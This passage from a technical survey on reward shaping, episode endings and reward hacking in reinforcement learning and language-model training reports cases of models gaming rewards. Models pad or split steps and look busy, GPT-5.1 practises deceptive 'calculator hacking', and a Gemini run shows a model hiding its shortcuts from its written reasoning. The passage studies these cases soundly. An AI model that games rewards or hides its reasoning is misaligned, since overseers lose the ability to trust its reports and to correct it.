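The agent never sees the costs and can learn about them only from the stops. If it knew them, the correct target would be

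r + (1 − ρ)V(s′)

This target lies between the targets for termination and truncation. It equals r if the observer is certain to stop the agent, and r + V(s′) if there is no risk of that. The chance of surviving the step replaces the discount factor.

Designers can use the same formula to impose their own limits, as Chane-Sane and colleagues did for a four-legged robot. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) multiplies the discount factor by e^−λc, where c is the size of a violation and λ sets the severity of the penalty. With λ = 1, a violation of 0.1 reduces the agent's future reward by about 10 percent. The simulation continues after a violation, and the learner still bootstraps at time limits, so one program can treat each kind of ending differently.

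Tennenholtz and colleagues train three networks to predict stops from the agent's recent actions. Their method gives the policy the estimated total cost as an extra input and uses the estimated chance of survival as the discount factor. They tested it in a driving game that rewarded the car for overtaking. In one version, the simulated passenger disliked the car collecting coins. In the other, the stops came from a model trained on 512 stops by five people. The table gives the average reward over five runs, with standard deviations.

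| Method | Coins | Human stops |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary policy gradient | 5.3 ± 0.8 | 4.9 ± 1.5 |
| Policy gradient with a penalty for each stop | 5.9 ± 1.4 | 7.4 ± 1.7 |
| Their method | 8.7 ± 1.4 | 8.3 ± 1.3 |
| Their method without the survival discount | 6.9 ± 0.6 | 5.9 ± 0.7 |

The advantage over a simple penalty is clear for the coins but small for the human stops, given how much the runs varied. Penalizing the agent at every step for its estimated cost raised the average to 11.8 for the human stops, but lowered it from 8.2 to 2.3 on a simplified version of Breakout.

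Collisions can fall into either category. *ReBound* (2026), a study of fast driving, notes that ending the episode at a collision makes the learner estimate the return only up to the first one. If the collision penalty is fixed, the learner then treats a light scrape as being just as bad as a crash that takes the car a long time to recover from. That is appropriate if any collision ends the drive in practice, but if a racing car can continue, the learner needs to distinguish between the two.

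Tennenholtz and colleagues argue that avoiding termination and earning reward are aligned goals, because an agent that survives longer can collect more reward. This holds in their model because no reward is negative, so extra steps can't lower the total.

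## Partial credit, length penalties and cut-offs in training language models

A language model can end its own episode at any point by producing the marker that closes its response. If it doesn't, the training program cuts the response off at a maximum number of tokens or, for a model that works by calling tools, at a maximum number of turns. These limits correspond to ending a robot's episode early. Shaping rewards give the model extra credit for correct intermediate steps, for following a format, for using a tool or for keeping the answer short. The effect of this credit depends partly on how the training method turns rewards into updates.

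### Scoring each response against its group

Methods without a learned value function need another source for the baseline. *Group-relative* methods get one by having the model answer the same prompt several times and comparing the answers. In the best-known method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), response i gets the score

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r)

where r stands for the rewards of all the responses in the group and std is their standard deviation, a measure of how widely they spread. If the only reward comes at the end, every token in the response gets this same score. With a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, a group of eight works out as follows.

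| Correct responses | Score of a correct one | Score of a wrong one |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 8 | – | 0 |
| 1 of 8 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 4 of 8 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 of 8 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 of 8 | 0 | – |

When all eight rewards are equal, each one equals the mean, so every score is 0 and the reward has no effect on the model. The corridor agent that never reached the goal had the same problem, but here it also occurs when every answer is right. A model that solves each problem 5 percent of the time gets eight identical rewards in 66 percent of its groups. If it instead solves a tenth of the problems half the time and never solves the rest, that share rises to 90 percent.

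Dividing by the standard deviation can also make a small shaping reward count as much as a correct answer. Suppose all eight responses in a group fail, and one of them gets an extra 0.01 for running a command. Its score is +2.65, the same as if it had been the only correct answer. Cutting the credit to 0.001 still gives +2.65, because the standard deviation shrinks in proportion. A designer therefore can't make shaping harmless by giving it a small weight, because when every response in a group fails, the shaping reward alone determines the update.

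Some group-relative methods don't divide. Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, compared several and chose one that subtracts the average reward of the other responses from each response's reward. That method would give the response with the extra command a score of just 0.01.

### Credit for looking busy

A series of software-repair runs shows both the problem of identical rewards and what can go wrong when trying to fix it. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, trained a 14-billion-parameter model on about 280 bugs from SWE-bench, a benchmark of real problems reported in public software projects. The model worked in a sealed copy of each project and could run commands, edit files and run tests. It earned 1 if the project's tests passed at the end and 0 otherwise. Six runs followed, each meant to fix what had gone wrong in the one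 before.

| Run | Main changes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reward for passing tests only | Outputs shrank to about four tokens within some 30 steps |
| 2 | Limits on how fast the model's choices become predictable and how far it drifts from its starting point | Survived, with oscillations |
| 3 | Stronger limits, different learning rate | No collapse, but falling reward |
| 4 | Shaping rewards, different averaging of the loss | First stable reward, but early overfitting |
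| 5 | More bugs, constant learning rate | Collapsed at steps 18 to 22 |
| 6 | Lower and gradually falling learning rate, stronger limits, at most 10 turns | Stable to step 146, but no more bugs solved |

The more convincing of Verma's two explanations for the first collapse is the technical one, that successes were very rare and nothing in the update rule stopped the model's choices from becoming ever more predictable. Verma also describes the model as retreating from a task it could not win, but a four-token answer earned 0, the same as a long failed attempt, so the model was not quitting to escape a step cost.

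The shaping rewards gave credit for response length, commands run, output produced and code changes. Two failed attempts now usually earned different amounts, which solved the problem of identical rewards. But a model can earn all this credit without repairing anything. At the end of the sixth run, only about 5 percent of attempts passed any test, and the highest rewards still came from the same bugs as before. Verma concludes that the shaping reward had taught the model to look busy, and that the fault lay in what it rewarded rather than in shaping itself.

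The numbers support only part of this account. The average reward was about 0.196 at step 16 and 0.181 at step 146, so credit for activity wasn't rising either. The model may have learned to collect it in the first few steps, or may have been collecting it from the start. We also can't tell how much of the stability came from shaping. Verma presents the series as one change per run, but the fourth run changed both the loss and the reward, and the sixth changed several settings at once. Verma acknowledges that a model of this size might have failed under any reward.

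The easily earned credit was a poor measure of repair. The designer could align credit more closely with repair by rewarding each failing test that the model's changes fix, but 95 percent of attempts passed no test at all, so most groups would probably have gone back to identical rewards.

### Rewards for individual steps

In mathematics, a second model, called a *process reward model*, can give partial credit more directly by judging each step of a solution. Cheng and colleagues trained one on human judgments of individual steps, then used its scores to train a mathematics model with 7 billion parameters. They tried calculating the return as the usual sum of scores and as the lowest score among the remaining steps.

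| Reward | Average accuracy on five tests |
|---|---|
| None (the starting model) | 39.5% |
| Step scores, summed | about 30% at step 80 |
| Step scores, lowest one counts | 49.3% |
| Correct final answers only | 48.3% |
| Lowest step score, plus correct answers on a tenth of the problems | 53.3% |

With summed scores, training collapsed at step 25. The process reward model tended to give high scores to steps that planned a solution and low scores to steps that made mistakes carrying it out, so the language model learned to plan without solving anything. Suppose three planning steps score 0.8 each, and a full attempt adds two correct steps at 0.5 each and four wrong ones at −0.6 each. The full attempt totals 1.0, while stopping after the plan earns 2.4. Ten more planning steps would raise the plan's total to 10.4.

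Counting only the lowest score removes the gain from padding, because thirteen planning steps are then worth 0.8, the same as three. But a model still never loses by ending its response early, since the lowest score in a list can only stay the same or fall as the list gets longer. Training with these scores alone eventually led to this problem. From training step 270, the step rewards kept climbing while correct answers fell sharply, and the model produced replies such as "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing at all. Cheng and colleagues attribute this to the process reward model, which scores each step without information about whether anything follows. Both explanations suggest the same fix, a reward that depends on the finished answer, and checking answers on a tenth of the problems was enough to keep training stable.

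That stability is better evidence for the mixed reward than its higher accuracy. Most of the gain from 49.3 to 53.3 percent comes from a single test of 40 questions, on which the model got nine more right. Averaged over the other four tests, the two scores differ by less than one point. The mixed reward also led to higher scores with two other starting models, by 2 and 3 points. The step scores saved time, since the model needed only about 30 percent as many training steps to match the accuracy it reached with checked answers alone.

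The baseline caused another failure in one version, where Cheng and colleagues subtracted the group's average reward per step from each step's reward. If that average is 0.2, a solution with a total reward of 1 keeps 0.8 when it has one step and nothing when it has five. The subtraction acts as a penalty on each step, and the model learned to write its whole solution as one enormous step. A baseline is harmless only if it doesn't depend on what the model does next, but here the total subtracted grew with the number of steps the model went on to write.

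*ScalePRM* (2025) found that models split or merge steps depending on the reward formula. When part of the reward was the fraction of steps judged correct, models broke simple operations into many small steps. A solution with one wrong step in four scores 0.75, but splitting each correct step into five raises that to 15 out of 16, or 0.94, without correcting the mistake. Under another formula that divided by the number of steps, models put the entire solution into one step to score 1 out of 1. Some also appended a different problem to the response, and the reward model graded that problem instead of the real one. Training rewards reached their maximum while test accuracy fell almost to zero.

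A step can also be correct but useless. *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* (2026) rewarded small models for each sentence of reasoning that agreed with the source text. The models learned to write sentences that agreed with the text but added no information. The paper's fix compares each sentence with the most similar earlier one and penalizes it if it adds too little. A simpler rule, which penalized a sentence for every earlier sentence it resembled, risked punishing useful steps in long solutions, which naturally return to the same subject.

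*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) reports two problems with the rewards used to train a model to write critiques like those of human reviewers. The first reward measured *recall*, the share of the human's points that the model also made. The model learned to write many critiques, since a list of 30 that includes all three human points has perfect recall. The researchers switched to a measure that also counts the share of the model's critiques that match, which would give that list only 0.18 out of 1. Late in training, the model began repeating identical critiques. If there are three human points and one of the model's three critiques matches one of them, the model scores 0.33. Ten copies of the matching critique raise the score to 0.48 if the grader counts every copy as a match. The process reward, which scored the critiques, went up while the reward for the final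 judgment went down. The researchers then told the grader to check for repetition first.

Splitting, padding and repetition all fail the looser version of the loop test, because the model can always write another sentence.

### Length penalties

Long responses take more computing time and give errors more chances to accumulate, but they also let a model reason and correct itself. The simplest way to shorten them is a small penalty per token, which has the same effect as the corridor's step penalty. Suppose a correct answer earns a reward of 1, the penalty is 0.01 per 1,000 tokens, and a model solves a hard problem 5 percent of the time by writing 8,000 tokens. Its average return is 0.05 − 0.08 = −0.03. Giving up at once returns almost exactly 0, so training pushes the model to give up unless it can succeed more than 8 percent of the time.

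Group-relative scoring makes this worse. If a group has eight wrong answers, seven with 4,000 tokens and one with 1,000, the rewards differ only by the length penalty on 3,000 tokens, but dividing by the group's standard deviation gives the short answer a score of +2.65. Training then pushes the model as hard toward the short wrong answer as it would toward the only correct answer in a group. In a group of eight correct answers, one that is 10 tokens shorter than seven equally long ones also gets +2.65, so the size of the penalty hardly matters there either.

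A designer can avoid the first problem by applying the length penalty only to correct answers. A wrong answer then receives 0 at any length, and a correct answer of 8,000 tokens receives 0.92, so trying has a higher expected reward than giving up whenever the success rate is above zero. Groups in which every answer is wrong again have no effect on training.

A discount factor below 1 has nearly the same effect as adding a length penalty. If the only reward is 1 for a correct answer at the end, γ = 0.9999 makes that reward worth about 0.90 after 1,000 tokens and 0.45 after 8,000, while a wrong answer is worth 0 whatever its length. Yang and colleagues note that researchers have barely explored this way of controlling length.

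LCPO puts a target length in the prompt and combines the reward for a correct answer with a penalty based on length, so the model can learn to work within different budgets. Including the target also meets the condition from research on time limits that an agent should be able to observe how much time it has. LEASH adjusts the penalty during training, raising it when responses exceed the target and lowering it when they are shorter, so the designer doesn't have to guess a fixed weight. But because the adjustment depends on length, the penalty can grow on hard problems that need long answers, where the model most needs room to try.

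### Answers cut off at the limit

With a token limit, the designer must decide how much reward to give an unfinished answer. ThinkPrune, another method that Yang and colleagues describe, gives zero reward to any response over the limit and tightens the limit in stages. The stages help avoid the identical-rewards problem. If a model needs about 6,000 tokens to solve a problem, a sudden limit of 3,000 gives every response zero reward and the model learns nothing. A limit near 6,000 still rewards the shorter correct answers, so the model learns to write more briefly before the limit tightens again.

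DAPO, a 2025 variant of GRPO, instead applies a penalty that starts at a threshold and grows with the overrun. If the penalty rose from 0 at 8,000 tokens to 1 at 10,000, a response of 8,500 tokens would lose 0.25 and one of 9,500 would lose 0.75. Rewards then differ even when every response in a group is too long, so the model can learn to write shorter ones. The penalties on the four-legged robot's joint limits had the same advantage over outright termination. But the sign argument still applies. If a problem takes 9,500 tokens, attempting it earns more on average than a quick wrong answer only when the attempt succeeds more than 75 percent of the time.

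A third option is to *mask* cut-off answers, which means leaving them out of the update altogether. If a group of eight has three correct answers, two wrong ones and three that ran out of tokens, the update uses only the five that finished.

| Treatment of cut-off answers | Correct | Wrong | Cut off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as wrong | +1.29 | −0.77 | −0.77 |
| Count as wrong, with a penalty of 1 | +1.15 | 0 | −1.15 |
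| Leave out | +0.82 | −1.22 | no update |

Masking keeps sound reasoning from being counted as a mistake just because it ran too long. However, it also makes running out of tokens a better outcome for the model than finishing with a wrong answer, so training gives it no reason to stop when it is unsure. The extra penalty makes a wrong answer neutral and exceeding the limit the worst outcome, which favours guessing before the limit.

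How to treat an answer cut off by a length limit depends on whether the limit is part of the task, just as it does when choosing between termination and truncation for robots. If users will face the same limit, an unfinished answer is a failure. If the limit only saves computing time during training, the learner should ideally add an estimate of the reward that would have followed. GRPO has no value function to estimate this, so the nearest substitute is masking, which removes the false penalty but doesn't replace it with a correct value.

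Rewarding a correct answer in an unfinished response is riskier still. Cheng and colleagues ran their mixed reward on another 7-billion-parameter model with the step rewards doubled. Up to training step 360, none of the correct responses were cut off or highly repetitive. At step 361 some were both, and they still earned the full reward because the checker found the right answer in them. Training collapsed four steps later. They tried giving such responses 0 whenever a program detected the repetition, but this helped little because the model learned to repeat itself in ways the program missed. A rule against all cut-off responses would not depend on detecting repetition, though a model could still repeat itself and stop just before the limit.

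### Credit for using a tool, pressure on written reasoning

GPT-5.1 is the most widely used model known to have learned from misplaced credit of this kind. OpenAI found that it sometimes used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for information. The company traced this "calculator hacking" to a training bug that rewarded superficial use of the web tool, and reported that the behaviour made up most of the model's deception after release. The model could earn credit just by doing a sum in the browser, much as the soccer robot could earn it just by touching the ball.

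Calculator hacking persisted beyond the model in which it first appeared. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues tested a way to forecast a new model's misbehaviour by replaying real conversations with it before release. For GPT-5.4, they forecast 1.7 cases of calculator hacking per 100,000 responses, but the actual rate was 35.2. They attribute this error, their largest, mainly to differences between the test setup and the real product. The method did better in hindsight on GPT-5.1, where an automated audit of replayed conversations would have found the behaviour before release.

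Training can also put direct pressure on a model's written reasoning. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), which Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, examines a training run that did this. Over the run, words associated with shortcuts became 61 percent less frequent in the reasoning, but features of the solutions that suggest shortcuts became 26 percent more frequent. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 percent to 36.4 percent.

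If the number of shortcuts rose by the same 26 percent, every 100 at the start became 126 at the end, with unmentioned ones rising from 11 to 46 and openly discussed ones falling only from 89 to 80. The model's reporting of shortcuts therefore changed far more than its use of them. A penalty on the reasoning could have this effect. Suppose the model receives a reward of 1 for a shortcut and a penalty of 0.5 for mentioning it. It then gets 0.5 for a shortcut it mentions, 1 for one it doesn't and 0 for an honest failure, so it gains most by taking the shortcut and leaving it out of its reasoning.

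This small run did not feed into any released model, but it had a useful comparison. In a similar run after Google had hidden the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the direct pressure caused the drop. Yang and colleagues cite an earlier study that found the same pattern: light pressure on a model's reasoning could improve its performance, but strong pressure taught it to hide its intentions. This adds to the harm of the shortcuts themselves, because written reasoning is one of the easiest places for a designer to notice that a reward is wrong.

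### Which classical results carry over

Potential-based shaping carries over to language models, and the proof becomes simpler. *Meta-Learned Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) restates the theorem for models trained on human preferences. Training usually also penalizes these models for drifting from a reference model, but the theorem still holds because a proper potential adds the same total reward to every response to a given prompt, which leaves the best balance between reward and drift unchanged.

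Because a language model's state includes everything it has written, a designer can define the potential of a text as the credit the model has earned in it so far. With γ = 1, the shaping reward for each step then equals the credit for that step, whatever the credit is for. At the end, the potential must return to zero, so the final shaping reward subtracts all the credit earned. A model that earned 0.1 for each of eight tool calls would lose 0.8 on the last token. Step credit is therefore guaranteed to preserve the best policy if and only if the designer subtracts it at the end.

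Taking the credit back also removes its benefit when whole responses are scored relative to their group. Every total returns to the task reward, so the responses in a group of failures again all receive the same reward. Any other potential gives the same result, because all the responses in a group start from the same prompt and lose the same amount. In the corridor, adding a potential could at least change the noise for a full-return learner, but here even the noise stays the same. Potential-based credit would have kept Verma's model from gaining by looking busy, but it would also have removed the reward differences that the shaping was meant to create.

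A learner that bootstraps could still benefit early in training, but few language-model methods bootstrap. The results on potentials that speed up early learning, on estimating the reward beyond a cut-off and on discounting as a length control all come from experiments with robots, games and grids, and nobody has yet tested them systematically on language models. The mechanism behind the sign argument doesn't need such a test, because it depends only on training favouring higher returns and on the model being able to end its response. Researchers still need to measure how often models reach the point where giving up scores better than trying.

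## Telling a wrong specification from a search that got stuck

A trained agent can behave badly for three reasons that are hard to tell apart by watching it. The shaping rewards or termination rules may have made the bad behaviour earn more than the intended one, in which case the designer has to correct them. The intended behaviour may earn more, but the agent never found it, and the designer has to help the search. Or the task reward itself may be wrong, so that even a perfect learner with no shaping would behave just as badly, and the designer has to redefine that reward.

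### Scoring two policies under two rewards

To find the fault, the designer can score the learned policy and the intended policy under both the training reward and the task reward.

| More training reward | More task reward | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Learned policy | Intended policy | Shaping or termination changed the best behaviour |
| Intended policy | Intended policy | The search got stuck |
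| Learned policy | Learned policy | The task reward is wrong |

In the remaining case, the intended policy earns more training reward than the learned policy but less task reward. This means the task reward is wrong, the shaping happens to hide the error, and the search also got stuck.

Three versions of the corridor from earlier sections each show one fault. In all three, the intended policy is to walk straight to the goal. The learned policy's number comes first in each pair.

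| Version | Learned policy | Training reward | Task reward | Fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 for each step right | Pace between cells 3 and 4 | 50 against 17 | 0 against 10 | Shaping |
| Step cost of 0.1 | Walk into the pit | −0.3 against 9.3 | 0 against 10 | Search |
| Reappearing coin in cell 4, potential-based shaping | Pace between cells 3 and 4 | 47 against 8 | 50 against 11 | Task reward |

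The training score has to use the learner's own discount factor, because the learner maximizes the total discounted at that rate. Knox calculates in the lecture slides *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems* that, for a self-driving car that acts ten times a second with γ = 0.99, a reward 23 seconds away counts for a tenth of its value. A detour whose benefit comes after a minute can therefore score lower than the alternative under the learner's discounting, even if it scores higher without discounting.

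The designer also needs an intended policy to score, but may not have one, since training was meant to produce it. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* suggests taking a recorded attempt that contains the bad behaviour and editing it just enough to remove that behaviour. If the corrected attempt scores lower than the original, the reward probably has a loophole.

Among the characters that Peng and colleagues trained to copy human motions, one trained on the backflip without early termination scored 0.379, and one trained with the full method scored 0.791. Both were tested without early termination, so the scores use the reward that the first character had trained on. A proper backflip earned about twice as much under that reward, which means the search got stuck. The character that only hopped backward is harder to classify. It scored 0.730, only 0.06 less than a real flip, so the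 search failed there too, but under a reward that hardly distinguished a hop from a flip. In CoastRunners, the specification was wrong, because the game's score was the whole task reward and the boat scored more by circling in the lagoon than it could in any normal race.

The reward may still be wrong when the test result is "stuck", because the test compares only the learned policy with the intended one. Suppose an agent gets +1 for each step to the right but has so far learned only to walk into the pit. It earns 0 and the intended policy earns 17, so the result is "stuck". But walking to cell 9 and pacing there earns 53, and a better learner would find that policy next.

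### A definition that covers every pair of policies

To rule out such surprises, a designer would have to compare all policies. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, built the first formal definition of reward hacking on that idea. Let J₁(π) be the expected return of policy π under the true reward, and J₂(π) its expected return under the proxy, the reward used for training. The two rewards are *hackable* if there are policies π and π′ with

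J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

Switching from π′ to π would then raise the proxy return and lower the true one. If no such pair of policies exists, the rewards are *unhackable*.

Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, where each clean room is worth 1 to the robot's owner. If the proxy rewards only the attic, cleaning the attic alone earns a proxy reward of 1 and a true reward of 1, while cleaning the other two rooms earns a proxy reward of 0 and a true reward of 2. This proxy is hackable because it ranks the first choice above the second, while the true reward ranks them the other way. If the proxy gives 1 each for the attic and the bedroom, no choice of rooms produces such a reversal.

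Even that proxy fails once the robot may act at random. A robot that cleans the attic half the time and nothing else has an expected proxy reward of 0.5 and a true reward of 0.5. One that always cleans just the kitchen earns 0 and 1, so the two rewards rank these robots in opposite order. Skalse and colleagues proved that, over all policies that may choose actions at random, a proxy is unhackable only if it is constant or ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does. This is because when two rankings differ, some pair of policies ties in one but not in the other, and a small change in probabilities turns that tie into a disagreement. The result still holds when only nearly optimal policies are compared. But for a finite set of policies, useful unhackable proxies always exist, provided the policies don't all behave identically.

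Potential-based shaping passes this strict test because it preserves the ranking of all policies. The corridor's step penalty fails it, although the best policy stays the same. The unskilled agent from the earlier example, which reached the goal one time in five, had a task return of 2 and a training return of −2. Walking into the pit gives a task return of 0 and a training return of −0.3. Training the agent to walk into the pit therefore raises its training return and lowers its task return, as the definition describes.

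This makes it harder to tell a wrong reward from a stuck search. The search failed to reach the intended policy, but the step cost also pushed the agent in the wrong direction from the policy it started with. The designer can fix the problem either by starting from a more skilled policy or by removing the step cost.

Skalse and colleagues call their definition "arguably too strict". It doesn't account for how much true reward the agent loses or how likely training is to reach the policies in question. It also treats policies with low proxy reward and high true reward the same as the reverse, so a dishwashing reward counts as hackable if some policy would solve climate change and leave the dishes dirty. An agent learning to wash dishes is unlikely to find that policy, and hackable rewards need not lead to hacking in any case.

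*Correlated Proxies* (2024) offers a looser definition, which starts from a reference policy such as typical human driving. The proxy must correlate with the true reward under that policy. It is hackable if the policy that maximizes it earns less true reward than the reference policy, or

J₁(best policy under the proxy) < J₁(reference policy)

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) adopts this version and notes that it is less strict. The corridor's step cost is not hackable in this sense, since the best policy under it reaches the goal. But testing only the best policy won't show a designer that a learner may get stuck at the pit long before it finds that policy.

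### Which fault is more common

Irpan wrote in 2018 that "reward hacking is the exception" and that poor local optima are much more common. In one of his examples, HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, learned to move forward lying on its back. Irpan guesses that it first found that falling forward earned more than standing still, then that a strong push turned the fall into a backflip that earned a little more. From there, sliding on its back was easier to learn than getting up and running. In another example, a two-part arm meant to reach a target learned to spin at top speed, because its initial settings produced extreme forces and exploration never led it to a different behavior.

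Repeated runs give better evidence. Irpan trained a controller to balance a pendulum ten times, changing only the random seed, the number that determines the program's random choices. Seven of the runs worked. The reward was the same in all ten, so it can't by itself explain the three failures. Rerunning with new seeds is an easy way to apply the test, because a successful run supplies the intended policy to compare with. If every run fails, the designer learns less, because the cause could be a bug, bad settings or bad luck, as Irpan remarks. Fixing the bugs in this program took weeks.

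Several earlier cases fit this view. The humanoid that earned nearly 5,000 points by standing still could have earned 6,000 by walking, and the wolves that ran into boulders learned to hunt when training continued. Irpan lists the navigation agent that fled the room under badly defined rewards, but its search probably got stuck too, if a skilled navigator would have finished above 0.

By contrast, the boat and the StarCraft agents in the collection by Dharna and colleagues found behaviour that really did earn more reward. However, the collection's 26 anecdotes were chosen because they were surprising, and a robot arm spinning uselessly would rarely qualify. Irpan bases the claim on experience and gives no count, so we can't use either source to estimate how often each fault occurs.

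Skalse and colleagues cite a more useful figure from an experiment in which Pan and colleagues tested deliberately faulty rewards. Training led to reward hacking in five of nine settings, so a faulty reward often does no visible harm to a particular learner. That can change as learners improve. HalfCheetah had served as an example of a stuck search, but a later, stronger search exposed a loophole there too, finding a cartwheel that beat earlier scores by so much that it broke the simulator. Irpan's ranking was plausible for the robots of 2018, but we should expect reward hacking to account for a larger share of failures as search improves.

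### Driving rewards that favour a crash

A designer can also check a reward without training anything. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* did this for published work on self-driving cars. It reviewed 19 papers and examined ten of them closely, mostly with help from the people who wrote them. It applied eight checks. Four of them identify actual faults:

- The reward includes shaping that nobody has shown to be safe.
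- It ranks two drives differently from the way people would.
- It accepts too much risk.
- It pays for a loophole that a trained car has already found.

The other four are warning signs, such as an outcome that the reward leaves out or counts twice.

Thirteen of the 19 papers used shaping rewards. One penalized changing lanes, which would discourage a car from moving away from an erratic driver. Eight of the ten papers examined closely used shaping rewards. None of the eight separated them from the task reward or discussed whether they changed the best policy, and only three reported their cars' returns. Without the return, a reader who sees frequent collisions can't tell whether the algorithm failed to maximize the reward or the reward penalized collisions too little.

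As reported earlier, seven of the nine rewards failed the ranking check because they scored crashing halfway through a trip above staying parked. Knox writes out some of these rewards in full. One, from 2019, gives up to 1 per step for speed and deducts 10 for a collision, so ten steps at full speed offset a crash. Another, from 2018, gives 1 for arriving and deducts 10 for a collision. It correctly scores staying parked above a trip that is sure to end in a crash. But if we ignore its tiny step penalty, ten arrivals offset one crash, so a car that crashes on fewer than one trip in 11 scores better by driving. Even the strictest of the nine rewards would score driving above staying parked for a car that crashes about 2,000 times as often as the paper's rough estimate for a drunk teenager.

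These results show what the rewards favour, but the paper trained no cars, so they don't show how cars trained on those rewards behaved. A car that crashes often might still do so because it learned poorly. The paper also calculated returns without discounting, although nearly all the original systems used discounting.

Knox recommends writing the task reward first, keeping any shaping in a separate function and plotting both returns during training to make such cases easier to diagnose. If the shaped return rises while the task return falls, the shaping is at fault. If both stay low, the search is probably stuck. If both rise while the behaviour stays bad, the designer should check the task reward.

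### Rewards fitted to one algorithm

Most designers don't distinguish a wrong reward from a search that got stuck. They write a reward, train an agent, watch it and adjust the reward until the agent does well. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 24 practitioners and found that 92 percent had designed their latest reward this way. A designer who treats every bad policy as a sign of a bad reward will sometimes rewrite a sound reward because the learner got stuck, and the new reward may suit only that learner.

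Booth and colleagues call a reward *overfit* if it beats another reward with the algorithm and settings the designer tried but loses to it across a wider range of algorithms and settings. They tested for this in a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. An agent can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and at every step it has a 10 percent chance of becoming thirsty. The true score is the number of steps, out of 200, on which the agent isn't hungry. A reward for this task consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

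One such reward led to a total score of 232,055 over 5,000 training episodes with DDQN, an algorithm that learns action values, but only 107 with A2C, a policy-gradient method. The best policy under this reward was correct at least when food and water were close together, so the gap suggests a problem with the search. This was not a rare case. When the researchers ranked 107 rewards by how well each algorithm learned from them, the rankings for different algorithms were mostly unrelated.

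They then gave 30 people with training or experience in reinforcement learning an hour to choose a reward, an algorithm and its settings for this task. Of the 22 who tried several rewards and submitted one that worked in the easier layouts, 15 had overfit, meaning they had tried and dropped a reward that did much better than the one they submitted when used with at least one standard algorithm.

To check the rewards themselves, Booth and colleagues used *value iteration*, which calculates a nearly optimal policy directly from the rules of the environment. Value iteration doesn't depend on exploration, so a bad result has to come from the reward or the discount factor. In the easier layouts, 83 percent of the submissions produced the right policy, compared with 47 percent when food and water were in opposite corners.

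The most common mistake was to rate how good each state is and ignore how rewards add up. One participant gave 0.3 for being hungry but not thirsty, since that is better than being thirsty, and 1 for being neither. The best policy under this reward is to stay at the water and drink forever. The advantage of staying grows with the distance to the food. An agent finishes a three-step walk to the food without becoming thirsty 73 percent of the time, but a 16-step walk only 19 percent of the time, while an agent that stays at the water receives reward at almost every step.

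All the available algorithms could learn from the true score alone, but 97 percent of participants added shaping. The study covers one small grid, and many participants were students, so the percentages may not apply to professional projects. Value iteration also needs a complete model of the environment, which designers of robots and language models don't have. These designers can still try a second algorithm before they change the reward. If the second algorithm reaches the intended behaviour and earns more training reward, the first was stuck.

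### A cleaning robot that hides dirt

A small gridworld experiment makes the diagnosis easier by building in a known fault. Osei (2026), in *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, places four units of dirt and a bin in a 5 × 5 grid. A robot can carry dirt to the bin, one unit at a time, or cover it with a rug. The robot is rewarded for every cell that no longer looks dirty to a sensor, so it earns 1 for either covering a unit or picking it up. The real goal is to deliver dirt to the bin, and Osei counts these deliveries, but the robot never receives that count.

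Before training, Osei scored two hand-written policies on 20 random layouts. The policy that covered dirt reached a sensor score of 24.0 with no deliveries, and the one that took dirt to the bin reached 23.9 with 3.6 deliveries on average. The sensor reward hardly distinguishes the two, and discounting favors covering dirt because it is quicker.

The robot seldom found dirt by chance, so Osei added potential-based shaping that used the distance to the next dirt or to the bin. This was sensible in an experiment about a faulty task reward, because a direct reward for approaching dirt could have added a second fault and obscured the cause of any bad behaviour. The paper doesn't say whether the potential drops to zero at the 40-step limit, as the theorem may require. Any leftover potential would be small after discounting, since 0.95⁴⁰ is about 0.13.

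With this training reward, the robot learned to cover dirt and delivered none. Osei then deducted 2 each time the robot covered dirt, and another 2 if it was still carrying dirt at the end.

| | Sensor reward only | With deductions |
|---|---|---|
| Final sensor score | 23 | 23 |
| Units covered | 2 | 0 |
| Units delivered | 0 | 2 |

Covering a unit now earns 1 − 2 = −1, while delivering one still earns 1. The sensor score is the same in both columns, so a designer who watched only that score would have missed the difference.

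Besides adding the deductions, Osei trained the second robot for 800 episodes instead of 500 and drew half of each training batch from demonstrations of honest cleaning. The demonstrations were included because covering dirt takes one action, while delivering it takes a long sequence of them, so removing the incentive to cheat would not by itself have taught the robot to deliver. Because the experiment addressed the wrong reward and the difficult search together, we can't tell how much each remedy contributed. The paper reports that the second robot abandoned no dirt, but the paper's own accounts show one unit picked up and never delivered. The robot can't observe the time, which may have made the final deduction hard to learn from. All training took place on a single layout.

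### Constraints, penalties and terminations

Osei describes the deductions as a constraint, but a fixed deduction is a penalty. In *constrained reinforcement learning*, the designer sets a limit d on the expected total cost C(π), and the algorithm looks for the policy with the highest return J(π) that stays within it. A common method is to maximize

J(π) − λ(C(π) − d)

and adjust λ during training. While the cost is above the limit, λ rises, and when the cost is below the limit, λ falls. Osei kept λ at 2 throughout.

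A designer who uses a penalty has to guess the right weight, λ. At λ = 0.5, the robot would still gain 0.5 for each unit it covers, so it would keep covering. A constraint lets the designer set a limit on covering instead, and the algorithm finds the weight needed to meet it. The limit normally applies to the average across episodes, so single episodes can exceed it.

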